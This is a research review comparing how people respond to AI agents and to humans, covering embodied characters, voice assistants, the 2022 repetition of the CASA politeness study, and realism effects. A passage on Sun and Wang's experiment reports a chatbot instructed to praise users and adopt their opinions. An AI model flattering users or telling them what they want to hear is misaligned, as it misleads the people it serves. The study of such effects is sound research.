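People who imagined dealing with an agent expected much less rapport and understanding than people who imagined dealing with a human, but those who actually dealt with an agent did not find either lacking. In the live studies, it also made no difference whether software or a hidden person operated the agent.

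The habit theory offers a simple explanation. Someone reading about Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, spending an evening with her character has little to respond to except the word "software", while Mara hears a voice that answers what she has just said. If cues like that voice trigger social responses, a written scenario removes those cues and leaves only the reader's opinion of machines. The threshold model can also explain the low ratings in vignettes, because a paragraph of text has almost no behavioural realism. It explains the live result less easily, because judging a partner's empathy is fairly deliberate and should still depend on who the user thinks is in control.

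Part of the gap may come from what the studies measured. In the three that asked about commitment to the customer's needs, agents scored far lower than humans (−0.87), but scores for rapport, responsiveness and empathy did not differ significantly. The vignette studies may have asked about customer service more often, because such questions suit a written scenario about a shop or hotel. The reviewers tested each possible explanation separately, so their analysis cannot show how much of the gap comes from imagining the encounter and how much from the choice of question.

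Responsibility followed a similar pattern. Agents received much less credit or blame than humans in nine vignette studies (−0.63), but the gap was smaller and not significant in three live studies (−0.19). All the vignette studies were online and all the live ones were in laboratories, so the difference could also be due to the setting. Three studies are too few to show that there is no gap in live encounters.

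Marketing research, which relies heavily on vignettes, shows a related split between what customers report and what they do. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 327 studies that compared human staff with robots, chatbots or algorithms. Only 29.7% involved a real interaction. Customers rated the machines lower in warmth, competence and humanlikeness, and were less inclined to use them or buy from the company, but their actual choices and purchases did not differ significantly. Across all responses, the correlation was −0.127, equivalent to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

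Gelbrich and colleagues infer from this that customers may be sceptical of machines but still treat them much as they would staff. That fits Zhou and colleagues' results for trust. But studies that record behaviour probably use real interactions more often than studies of opinion do, so the gap between what customers think and do may partly be another difference between imagined and live encounters.

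### Changing only what people believe

Virtual reality allows a more direct test, because researchers can show everyone the same figure and tell half of them that a person controls it. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues pooled 20 such studies in 2023, with 911 participants. A positive number in their results means the figure scored higher when people believed a person controlled it, which is the reverse of the convention Zhou and colleagues used.

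Believing that a human controlled the figure raised social presence by 0.65 and evaluations of the figure by 0.30, but had no significant effect on how people behaved towards it. Felnhofer and colleagues concluded that belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic ones, as the threshold model predicts.

The two ratings count in favour of that model, since the habit theory gives no reason for them to change. But the social presence result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants who have just been told that a figure is a computer program may partly be repeating the instructions when they rate how much another person seemed to be there. The smaller effect on evaluations is harder to explain this way. The behaviour result does not help decide between the theories, because both predict that automatic behaviour will stay the same.

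The effect of belief on social presence was larger in neutral tasks than in unpleasant ones. Perhaps people under stress pay less attention to who or what controls the figure, but the pooled results cannot explain the difference.

An earlier review, *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (2018), found that believing a person controlled the character increased social presence in only about half of the studies it covered. The effect could still be real, since small experiments often miss real effects. The review also describes an experiment by Lim and Reeves, in which people playing a computer game were more physiologically aroused when they thought their opponent was an avatar than when they thought it was an agent. This result doesn't fit the division between automatic and deliberate responses, because arousal is highly automatic but still changed with what people believed.

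In *Does Humanity Matter?*, Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012) compared the effects of humanlike cues and of believing that one's partner is human in a live experiment. Participants answered three increasingly personal questions aloud. Half received them from a virtual woman who spoke and nodded, and half as text on a screen. In each half, the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with an artificial intelligence and others that they were dealing with another participant in the next room. An experimenter actually triggered every question. To make the story convincing, the text version with a supposed human partner paused for 15 to 30 seconds before the next question and displayed a message that the other participant was typing.

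The virtual woman held people's attention better than the text did, seemed more aware of them and received more favourable descriptions. Believing that the partner was human raised only social presence. Cues therefore had more effect than belief in this experiment, but the change in cues was large and the instructions differed by only a few sentences, so it does not follow that belief matters less in general.

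Nass's own group had already found evidence that people respond differently to a partner they believe is human. In a humour study described by Appel and colleagues, people chatted by text with what they believed was either a computer or a person. They responded socially to the computer, but more strongly to the supposed person. Nass and his colleagues acknowledged that this called into question their earlier claim that people treat the two alike, and suggested that social responses might be a matter of degree.

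### What a single average can hide

Before these reviews, the main pooled comparison was *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015). It combined perceptions, emotions, task performance and physiological measurements into one measure of social influence. Overall, it found that avatars have more social influence than agents, which supports the threshold model.

Zhou and colleagues object that such a measure hides differences between responses. By their figures, if half the studies in a review measured sharing (−0.65) and half measured trust in behaviour (−0.02), the equally weighted average would be about −0.33. That suggests a modest preference for humans in general, but it describes neither response. If only one study in ten measured sharing, the average would be −0.08, and a reader might conclude that people treat agents and humans alike. The two averages would differ only because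 researchers chose to measure sharing less often.

Fox and colleagues compared subjective with objective measures, which helps somewhat. But sharing money and relying on a partner are both objective measures, and they gave very different results in the later review. The "behaviour" category in the virtual-reality review could have the same problem. If most of its studies recorded simple reactions, such as how close people stood, the review could easily miss a difference in generosity.

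Effects can differ even within a narrow category. In Zhou and colleagues' results, people were about equally satisfied after dealing with agents and humans overall (0.09). They were clearly more satisfied with an agent when the two sides were opponents (0.49), but there was little difference in cooperative tasks (−0.08). Losing an argument to a machine may be less embarrassing than losing one to a person. If so, knowing that the partner is software can improve an encounter, and a single scale of social influence doesn't account for that possibility.

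### The politeness experiment, repeated in 2022

The politeness experiment is the best-known evidence for the habit theory. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated it at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Heyselaar followed the original scripts closely and also used a text-only desktop computer. Of the 132 participants, 74 rated the computer that had taught them on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

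| | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, published in 1994 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Repetition in 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Answers no longer varied less on the same computer either.

Heyselaar counted only ten people in each of these groups in the original study, which found a very large effect of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. The new result was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.31, calculated from the published figures. This rules out an effect close to the original's size, but a small one is still possible.

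Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s few people had internet access at home, and the original participants knew computers mainly as tools for email and word processing, so a machine that gave praise and asked for feedback was new to them. People today have had decades to get used to such machines. If this is right, social responses to chatbots and digital characters should also fade as people get used to them, perhaps within a generation.

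Heyselaar supports this with studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot in 2016 and to Amazon's Alexa, and with others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This evidence is weak because it depends on deciding afterwards which technologies were still new. Chatbots were hardly part of everyday life in 2003, and few people had become used to robots between 2016 and 2021.

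Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants assumed the two computers shared data through the cloud and were polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, since both new ratings are close to the 5.6 that the original computer received when it asked about itself and well above the 4.5 it received when a different computer asked. But Dutch students in 2022 may have had other reasons to rate a lesson on American dating habits higher than Stanford students did 30 years earlier. Researchers could easily test this explanation by telling participants that the computers are not connected.

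Others reply that a desktop computer is a poor guide to newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) defends the theory for chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and give richer social cues. An experiment described by Appel and colleagues provides some evidence for this from a character with a body. People rated the animated character MAX more favourably when MAX itself asked for their opinion than when they filled in a paper questionnaire. However, people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness, and Heyselaar left out the original paper condition for that reason.

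*One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people did not show robots the same consideration they showed humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. It cites this alongside Heyselaar's result as evidence against the theory. But Heyselaar found no sign of politeness to a computer at all, whereas the robot study shows only that people were less considerate to robots than to humans.

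The failed repetition counts most against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially to media, whatever their experience. It fits the three-factor theory better, because under that theory people who know more about machines should rely less on what they know about humans to understand them. It barely tests the threshold model, which does not specify whether a text-only computer reaches the threshold and so is consistent with either result.

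### Partners that run on language models

These pooled results mostly describe older agents. Zhou and colleagues finished their search in February 2024, and none of the studies of generative AI they found met their criteria. Most of the agents in their review followed rules, used older forms of machine learning or were secretly controlled by a person. Most participants met their partner only once.

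The gap in perceived competence is probably the most out of date, since current models outperform most people at many tasks. Richer conversation might also make agents more likeable. Zhou and colleagues doubt that the gap in generosity will close in the same way, because people's willingness to share money with an agent may depend on what they think it is and whether they think anything matters to it, rather than on how well it converses.

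They cite two newer studies of text, with different results. In one, people felt emotionally supported by messages from a language model but valued the support less once they learned that it came from AI. In the other, people could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still preferred the model's. Knowing that the partner is a machine may therefore matter more when people want sympathy than when they want an answer.

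## Does a visible body add to what words and voice do?

Much of the newest evidence about language-model partners comes from text chats, while companies are giving the same models faces and bodies. Both supporters and critics tend to assume that a body strengthens users' responses. To test this, researchers need two versions of one agent that say the same things in the same voice, only one of which has a visible character. Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, might only hear her character for one week and also see it the next. She would know it better by the second week, so a fair test would randomly assign many users to one version or vary the order in which they use both.

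Many well-known experiments changed more than the body. Sproull's career counsellors and Appel's virtual woman both spoke, while the comparison groups read text, so the voice may explain the results. Krämer's 2003 experiment on choosing something to watch came closer to isolating the body's effect because it also included a voice without a character, and the character still had an effect.

*Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that users hear but do not see, reports that earlier work suggests people usually have a worse experience without a visual form, although a voice alone can be better for tasks such as driving. The controlled comparisons support this general view less than one might expect.

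### What a face added before language models

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007), the main early review, collected 46 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without a humanlike figure, and pooled 25 of them. Adding a figure affected people's answers in questionnaires and interviews more than their behavior, such as how well they performed a task or remembered material. It also had a larger effect than making the figure behave more realistically.

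Overall, the effects were small. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in results, meaning that 97.5% of the differences between people's scores had other causes. If the groups with and without a face are the same size, we can convert this to standard deviations. The correlation r is the square root of the variance explained:

r = √0.025 ≈ 0.16

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.32

With a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, about 63% of the people who saw a face scored above the average of those who did not. That is large enough to interest a company with millions of users, but a study with 20 people in each group would usually miss it.

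The gap between ratings and performance has at least two possible explanations. People may enjoy a face without working any better, or they may notice that the researchers have added one and give the answers they think the researchers expect. The figures in these studies were much cruder than today's, and Yee and colleagues' definition did not require them to hold a conversation. A face might matter more if the agent can answer. The kind of figure may matter too. In an experiment by Nowak and Biocca (2003), which Arora and colleagues describe, people felt more social presence with a less humanlike image of their partner than with a highly humanlike one or no image.

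### Health assistants and exercise coaches

*Improving User Experience of Virtual Health Assistants* (Curtis, Bartel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 experiments in which adults interacted with at least two versions of a health assistant. Only three of the experiments in the main analysis compared an animated character with no character. Most of the results showed no significant effect, and a few were negative.

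Two of the three experiments suggest a reason. In one, by Lisetti and colleagues, people had a worse experience with a neutral-faced character that showed no empathy than with text alone, and a better one with an expressive, empathetic character. But the empathetic character also had extra dialogue, so its advantage may have come from the words.

The other experiment, by Nguyen and Masthoff, separated the effect of the character from that of the dialogue more cleanly by testing empathetic and unempathetic dialogue both with and without a character. People had a better experience with the character than with text when the dialogue was empathetic, but the character made little difference when it wasn't. Curtis and colleagues suggest that a humanlike figure leads people to expect humanlike warmth, and they are disappointed if it is missing.

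Five experiments in the review tested whether an assistant's empathy improved people's ratings of its personality. It did in the three that used animated characters, but not in the two that used only text. This fits the idea that a visible body adds to the effect of words, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and most studies in the review lasted a single session.

For exercise coaching, animated characters and text chatbots had more similar results. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents* (Luo, Aguilera and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of 17 agents. Seven of the eight animated characters and five of the six text chatbots had some positive effect. Luo and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it improved people's activity, their motivation or merely their opinion of the agent, so these totals are weak evidence about exercise itself.

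They also found three studies that directly compared a character with a text chatbot. The largest was a Dutch trial of an online programme called I Move, which started with 958 adults, about half of whom finished. The character and the chatbot were equally good at building a relationship and increasing activity. Both used text instead of speech, so the trial is a fairly direct test of adding a figure without a voice. One of the other studies found the character slightly more engaging. The other included only four older people and found advantages to each format.

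A poor body can also be a drawback. Users criticised five of the 11 animated characters in the review for faults such as robotic voices, slowness, unnatural movements and weak social skills. Better speech and animation have probably fixed some of these problems since 2021, but newer research does not show a clear preference for bodies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. In healthcare, people trusted text more than embodied or voice interfaces, although this finding rests on two papers by the same team. In more casual settings, a physical body increased trust.

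There is weak evidence that even a motionless figure might help people stay with a programme. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026) gave lonely students three sessions of online therapy exercises within a week during the Covid-19 pandemic. One group used a text website, another used the same website with a picture of a character, and a third visited a small robot that kept still. Thirty-nine students finished and four dropped out, all from the text group. If students were equally likely to leave either website, there would be about a one in 16 chance that all four dropouts came from the text group. This result is too weak to show that the picture kept anyone in the programme, but a study with several hundred students could test the effect cheaply.

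### The same tutor with and without a body

For one of the cleanest tests, reported in *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning*, Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues (2024) built a tutor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model and recruited 210 people online. Participants chose the topic they knew least about from a list that included quantum computing, blockchain and string theory. They typed at least five questions, and the tutor answered aloud in a synthetic voice.

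The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the tutor. The first had no body and showed its answers as text while it spoke. The second added an animated person whose movements did not depend on the tutor's personality. In the third, the animated person also expressed that personality through its face, gaze and gestures. In each version, half the tutors had instructions to be extroverted, friendly and polite, and half to be introverted and give short, unfriendly answers. This produced six groups of 35 people.

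Sonlu and colleagues expected the tutors with bodies to score higher, but they found no significant difference between the three versions in how much people thought they had learned, how good they thought the tutor was or how engaging they found it. The version did affect how neurotic the tutor seemed, but this result disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Changing a sentence in the language model's instructions had a clearer effect on engagement than adding an animated human, since people found the friendly tutors more engaging than the unfriendly ones.

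The written comments show what participants noticed. For each version, the table gives the number of participants, out of 70, whose comments fitted each description.

| Comment | No body | Body with standard movements | Body expressing personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's behaviour helped them learn | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| They learned something new | 48 | 47 | 54 |
| The voice was poor | 14 | 9 | 5 |
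| The tutor seemed robotic | 2 | 11 | 8 |

All versions of the tutor used the same speech software. When people could see a character, fewer complained about the voice, but more called the tutor robotic. The body may have changed what people criticized more than it changed how artificial the tutor seemed. Some participants said a human figure kept their attention, while one said "a chatbot would have basically had the same effect on me".

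Sonlu and colleagues chose their experiment's sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed one as small as the average in Yee and colleagues' review. Participants rated their own learning instead of taking a test. The version without a body also showed whole sentences on the screen, while the others showed about five words at a time above the character. Participants spent only about 20 minutes on the study, including the questionnaire. They had come to learn about physics or computing, and a face may matter more to someone who wants company.

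### Peer support by voice

A small study from New Zealand tested the effect of a visible body in more emotional conversations. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with training or experience in psychology or mental health to play a distressed first-year student. Each had four spoken conversations of five to seven minutes, two with a virtual human on a screen and two with only a voice. In each format, one agent was a general-purpose language model and the other followed techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as helping the student question a negative thought. The order varied between participants.

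After each conversation, participants rated the agent from 0 to 10. The voice-only versions had slightly higher averages on every question.

| Rating | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

The difference is about 0.3 of a standard deviation for trust and about 0.6 for addressing concerns. With only ten participants, a couple of people who disliked the virtual human could have produced either difference. Wen and colleagues intended the study to be mainly qualitative and did not test the differences for significance.

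The agents also differed in more than whether they had a visible body. The virtual humans ran on Soul Machines' platform, while the general-purpose voice-only agent was ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. If ChatGPT's voice was more natural or answered faster, people may have preferred it for that reason. The participants were also practitioners playing the role of distressed students, and students who are actually distressed may respond differently.

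The interviews are probably more useful than the scores. One participant valued "a friendly face that makes it easier to talk". Another was distressed when the character showed negative expressions, and a third found the character distracting or felt it did not match their own identity. Several thought a voice alone put less pressure on them and suited sensitive subjects better. One said that without a face they could imagine someone they trusted.

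A designer has to give a visible character a particular age, sex and expression, which will not suit some users. A voice leaves most of this unspecified. The feeling of pressure also fits Sproull's experiment, in which people were less relaxed with a talking face than with text. If users confide in software partly because nobody seems to be watching, a face that looks at them could make them less willing to confide.

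Wen and colleagues report that younger participants tended to like the virtual human's expressions and listening gestures, while older ones felt pressure or stigma. They suggest that people who grew up with digital technology may be more comfortable with such characters. But only three of the ten participants were over 35, so a larger study would need to test this.

### Imagining a chatbot in the room

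The strongest recent claim that a visible body matters comes from experiments in which participants never interacted with an embodied agent. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, who began with public posts about Replika. Some users said the app had relieved their stress, and others said it left them little time or desire to see friends.

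Gupta and her colleagues then asked 167 university students to read a scenario in which they interacted with a chatbot. The chatbot used empathetic language and emoticons in one version and gave standard, robotic replies in the other. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot reported feeling closer to it. They also reported better psychological wellbeing, which includes self-esteem and a sense of purpose, but worse social wellbeing, which concerns their relationships with people offline.

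In the second experiment, with 350 students, some imagined using a text chat. Others watched a video demonstration of augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the user's surroundings, and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their own room. When the chatbot was empathetic, the augmented reality version increased closeness and psychological wellbeing more than text chat did, but it also reduced the desire to spend time with people offline more.

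If this pattern held in real relationships, it would matter to both sides of the debate over companion characters, because a body would increase both the comfort and the harm. But the students only imagined the relationship. Their social lives could not have changed while they read a scenario and filled in a questionnaire, so their answers about friends are predictions or passing feelings. Students may also commonly believe that people who grow fond of chatbots neglect their friends, and the more vivid scenario may have brought that belief to mind more strongly.

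The augmented reality group also differed from the text group in more than the chatbot's body, because its participants watched a video and were told to picture the chatbot close by. Picturing a voice in the same chair might have increased closeness too. To isolate the body's effect, the researchers would need a group that imagined an invisible companion in the room, and eventually participants who used the real technology for weeks.

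*If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) gives more detail about what a body might change for people who already have AI companions. The researchers recruited 17 users from Reddit groups about AI companions. Twelve called their companion a close friend, and five called the relationship romantic. For three weeks, participants kept a photo diary of places and moments in which they talked with their companion or would have liked to. The researchers used AI to create pictures of the companions in those settings, as the user might see them through special glasses, and interviewed each participant about the pictures.

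Participants expected a body to make the companion feel more present and emotionally available, but also more intrusive. A definite body would limit what they could imagine, a concern similar to that of the participant in Wen's study who preferred to picture someone they trusted. It might also reveal a private relationship to other people. Users therefore had to think about when the companion should be visible, what it should look like and how it should behave around others. The risks raised included greater emotional dependence, disclosing more sensitive information, and following bad directions from a companion that seemed to know its surroundings.

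These people could draw on a real relationship, whereas Gupta's students had to invent one. But they had not used the glasses, and people who join Reddit groups about AI companions are probably more attached than most users. More than half of the participants also used apps such as Replika, Paradot or Ani, which already show a figure on the screen. Their worries therefore mainly concern a companion that leaves the screen and follows its user around, and are less useful for judging whether a voice assistant should have a face.

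### Does the body have to be physical?

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's body has a stronger effect on users when it shares their space. It pooled 34 studies that compared a physical robot with a version of it on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant difference in anthropomorphism, social presence or engagement.

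The average correlation between the type of robot and people's responses was −0.01 for anthropomorphism, −0.12 for social presence and −0.19 for engagement, where zero would mean that people responded alike to both types. The 95% confidence interval for social presence ran from −0.41 to 0.16. A correlation of −0.41 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.9 of a standard deviation, so the result is compatible with either no difference or a large one. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, which suggests that the task or the kind of robot matters.

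Other reviewers have reached the opposite conclusion. Konijn and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies that concluded people respond more positively and more socially to physical robots than to virtual characters. They also cite an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions more closely than those from a tablet with the same software and voice. Esterwood and colleagues point out that some earlier reviews described the studies without pooling their results, which may explain part of the disagreement.

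The finding gives no clear sign that on-screen characters lose much by being digital, which is mildly encouraging. Both versions of the robot had a body, so the comparison cannot show what a body adds to a voice.

### Adding a face to a commercial voice assistant

Most of these experiments used agents that researchers had built, which may be slower or less fluent than the services people use at home. Deskmate, software Hamada and Gu described in November 2026, avoids this by adding a character to an existing service. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the character has any effect. They are wary of assuming it will, and cite a four-week trial in which using voice instead of text made no significant difference to loneliness.

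In the browser version, the participant opens the voice mode of a service such as ChatGPT or Grok in a tab and shares that tab with Deskmate, which discards the video and uses the audio to animate the character. A desktop version opens the service in its own window and captures the audio there. Neither version uses a microphone or makes a transcript, so Deskmate never receives what the participant said.

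A researcher can randomly assign participants to see no character, a motionless character or one that moves as the assistant speaks. Comparing the motionless character with the moving one would show whether movement matters or people only need something to look at. The service's own interface, voice and way of generating replies stay the same in every group. Participants can join from home through a link, and Deskmate can record how long they use it and collect questionnaires.

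Deskmate measures the total effect of showing the character, including any effect the face has by changing the conversation. It does not isolate the direct effect, which is the difference the character would make if the conversation were identical.

Let Y(b, c) be how close a participant feels to the assistant, where b is 1 with a character and 0 without, and c is the conversation. C(1) and C(0) are the conversations that the same participant would have with and without the character. E stands for the average over participants:

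Total effect = E[ Y(1, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0)) ]

Direct effect = E[ Y(1, c) − Y(0, c) ]

Suppose that seeing the character adds 0.2 points to closeness when the conversation is fixed, and that it also leads people into more personal conversations, which add another 0.3. Deskmate would find a total effect of 0.5, while an experiment with a fixed conversation would find 0.2. A company deciding whether to add a face would want to know the total effect, because its customers will have whatever conversations the face encourages, while a psychologist who wants to know whether faces create closeness by themselves needs the smaller figure.

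Researchers cannot measure the direct effect of a face by comparing only the personal conversations in each group. Outgoing people might always talk about personal matters, while reserved people might do so only when they see a face. The personal conversations with a visible character would then come from both kinds of people, while those without one would come only from outgoing people. If outgoing people feel closer to any partner, this comparison would underestimate the face's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the content in advance, for example with a recording.

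Using a commercial service has other drawbacks. Its owner can change the voice or model during a study, so researchers need to record the date and version. To find out what people talked about, they have to get the conversation logs from the service with participants' consent.

Deskmate's character is also a limited test of bodies in general because it responds only to the assistant's voice. It cannot nod when the user hesitates or look concerned at bad news. Gratch's experiments suggest that well-timed nods help people speak more fluently, and the health assistant studies suggest that an unresponsive face can be worse than none. Even if Deskmate's character has no effect, a character that reacts to the user might.

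## Which features make a character seem human, and when does realism unsettle people?

In experiments, giving a voice-only agent a body has had small and inconsistent effects, possibly because the bodies vary so much, from a cartoon that nods at the right moment to a character with visible pores and a fixed stare. A feature can make a character seem more human without making people like it more, and people can become fond of a drawing that nobody would mistake for a person.

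In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, then describe what had made it seem human or not. Participants knew it was an AI, and it had been instructed not to claim human characteristics. About 32% of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it answered. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul.

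When asked directly, however, 75% of respondents rated the chatbot as conscious, whereas ratings for emotional capacities in Chen's video experiments were very low. Talking to the chatbot may explain part of the difference, but the wording may too, because "conscious" can mean little more than "alert".

### Faces, movement and gaze

People generally rate realistic faces well. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, pooled 13 studies in which 2,343 people rated digital figures on a screen or in virtual reality. They sorted the figures into low realism (cartoons and sketches), medium realism (human proportions, but stylised or blurred) and high realism (detailed skin and human anatomy). People rated the highly realistic figures as the most attractive. These figures also seemed more trustworthy than low-realism ones,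 by 0.55 of a standard deviation, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.09. These ratings are mostly first impressions, and finding a face attractive is very different from feeling close to the character.

In *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism*, Amadou, Haque and Yumak (2025) varied a character's face and its movement separately. Sixty-two people watched 20-second videos of a young woman speaking in a neutral, happy, angry or sad scene, but did not talk with her. Half saw a photorealistic version and half saw a less detailed one. Each person saw the face with full movement, with still eyebrows, and with the whole upper face still.

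The photorealistic face increased social presence, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Fuller movement made the character more attractive and its behaviour more realistic. Neither change significantly affected how appealing or likeable people found the character. According to the paper's abstract, both changes raised social presence and attractiveness, but the detailed results show that, of these two outcomes, the face affected only social presence and the movement only attractiveness.

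Facial movement can also make users respond more socially while making them less comfortable. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a review of 29 studies of live interaction, describes an experiment by Conrad and colleagues in which 75 people answered survey questions from an animated face. When the face moved more, people were nearly twice as likely to respond with words such as "yes" or "aha", but they felt less comfortable and found the face less natural. They enjoyed the interaction more, and found the character more personal, when it paused if they looked away and offered help if they needed it. How the character responded to them seems to have affected their enjoyment more than how much its face moved.

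Evidence on eye contact is harder to interpret. The same review describes extroverted characters that looked at users 90% of the time and introverted ones that did so 30%. Users felt more social presence with the extroverts, but they also had bolder posture and different emotions, so gaze may not explain the difference. In another experiment, 44 women played a game with a character, and those who found it uncanny did not look at it significantly less.

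### Voice and response delay

A voice can unsettle people even without a face. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, found that distorted human voices had a significant effect on listeners. Swapping an animated figure's human voice for a synthetic one, or the reverse, had no significant effect. Tone may matter more than whether the voice matches the face. In one live experiment in the review of 29 studies, 68% of people who met an unemotional character complained about its "irritating, bland voice tone". People also have trouble judging a voice separately from what they see. Users of Sonlu's tutor made fewer complaints about the same speech software when the tutor had a visible body.

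Slow answers remind users that they are talking to a machine, but a character can behave like a person while it prepares a reply. Arora and colleagues built a virtual café where 18 people held four conversations with a character named Alex. In each conversation, Alex behaved differently during the two-second waits.

| What happened during the wait | Humanlike (1 to 5) | Lifelike (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
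| Alex tapped his fingers or looked around | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Alex did nothing in particular | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Alex said something like "Hmm" | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| A loading symbol appeared | 3.00 | 3.39 |

The gestures made Alex seem significantly more human than the loading symbol did, but not significantly more human than doing nothing. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference. The spoken fillers worked poorly, perhaps because the software chose them at random from 24 recordings and they did not always suit the conversation. People liked Alex a little more with gestures than with the loading symbol (4.44 versus 3.89), but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

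The delay was about the same in all four conversations, so the experiment cannot show how much a faster reply would help. Arora and colleagues also describe a larger study of 360 people, in which spoken fillers that suited the conversation made an agent seem faster but did not necessarily make it more likeable than a loading symbol did.

### Friendly words and expressed emotion

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested in a second experiment whether a chatbot's style could make it seem more human. They assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of the text chatbot. One change gave it a human name, emoji, informal language and less regular response times. Another made it warm and empathetic and had it ask follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, the first change raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points and the second by 0.18. The two together raised ratings by 0.39,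 about the sum of their separate effects.

Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. The more humanlike chatbot did not gain trust in every country, whether Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust by questionnaire or by a game with real incentives. A style that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. The combined changes significantly increased humanlikeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Only about 100 people used each version in each country, so some of these national differences may be due to chance.

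Praise also makes a chatbot seem more like company, but it can backfire. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars by text with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone. The chatbot also either took the user's side or kept giving both sides of the argument. Praise increased social presence from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, which is about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The effect on how authentic the chatbot seemed depended on whether it also agreed with the user:

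| Chatbot's tone | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People seem to have become suspicious when the chatbot both flattered them and adopted their opinion. They found it more sincere when it agreed without flattering them, even though it was following instructions to tell them what they wanted to hear. Participants saw little difference between the two tones, rating the praising chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one. A more effusive companion might have a stronger effect in either direction.

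Showing emotion can make a visible character more likeable without making people respect it more. The review of 29 studies describes an experiment by Creed and Beale in which 50 people had about ten minutes of counselling from an animated face. The participants found an emotional face more likeable and caring than an unemotional one, but no more trustworthy or intelligent. In another experiment, more than half thought a happy character was friendlier, while others saw a "fake smile". The emotion also has to suit the situation. When a character lost a game to the user, looking joyful caused more stress than looking sad.

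### Remembering the user

There is little evidence on how a character's memory affects closeness, though it ought to matter a great deal, since people expect friends to remember past conversations. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people had two sessions with a chatbot presented as either a "Familiar" or a "Stranger". Closeness rose from 2.60 after the first session to 2.89 after the second, but the framing made no significant difference to how much people wanted to continue (5.00 for the Familiar and 4.60 for the Stranger).

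A second meeting may therefore increase closeness by itself. Participants who thought chatbots were more intelligent also felt closer to this one but wrote shorter replies. A stronger test would give everyone the same companion for several weeks and randomly switch off its memory for half of the participants.

Users do not always like it when a character remembers what they have told it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) collected accounts from users of AI companions, who described both successful continuity between conversations and unwanted reminders of things they had said. For example, a user may be touched when her character asks about a job interview she mentioned days earlier, but may not want it to bring up her father's illness while she is choosing a film.

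*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends letting users control what the chatbot remembers. It also warns that a stable personality and expressions of emotion can intensify attachment. This is design advice, not a measurement of how much each feature contributes to attachment.

### Mori's valley and three explanations

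In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how people's feeling toward an object, usually translated as "affinity", changes as the object becomes more humanlike. He based the graph on conjecture rather than measurements. Affinity rises from industrial robots to toy robots, then falls below zero for things that look almost human, such as a corpse or a lifelike artificial hand. It rises again as the likeness becomes perfect. The dip is known as the uncanny valley, and Mori thought movement would make it deeper.

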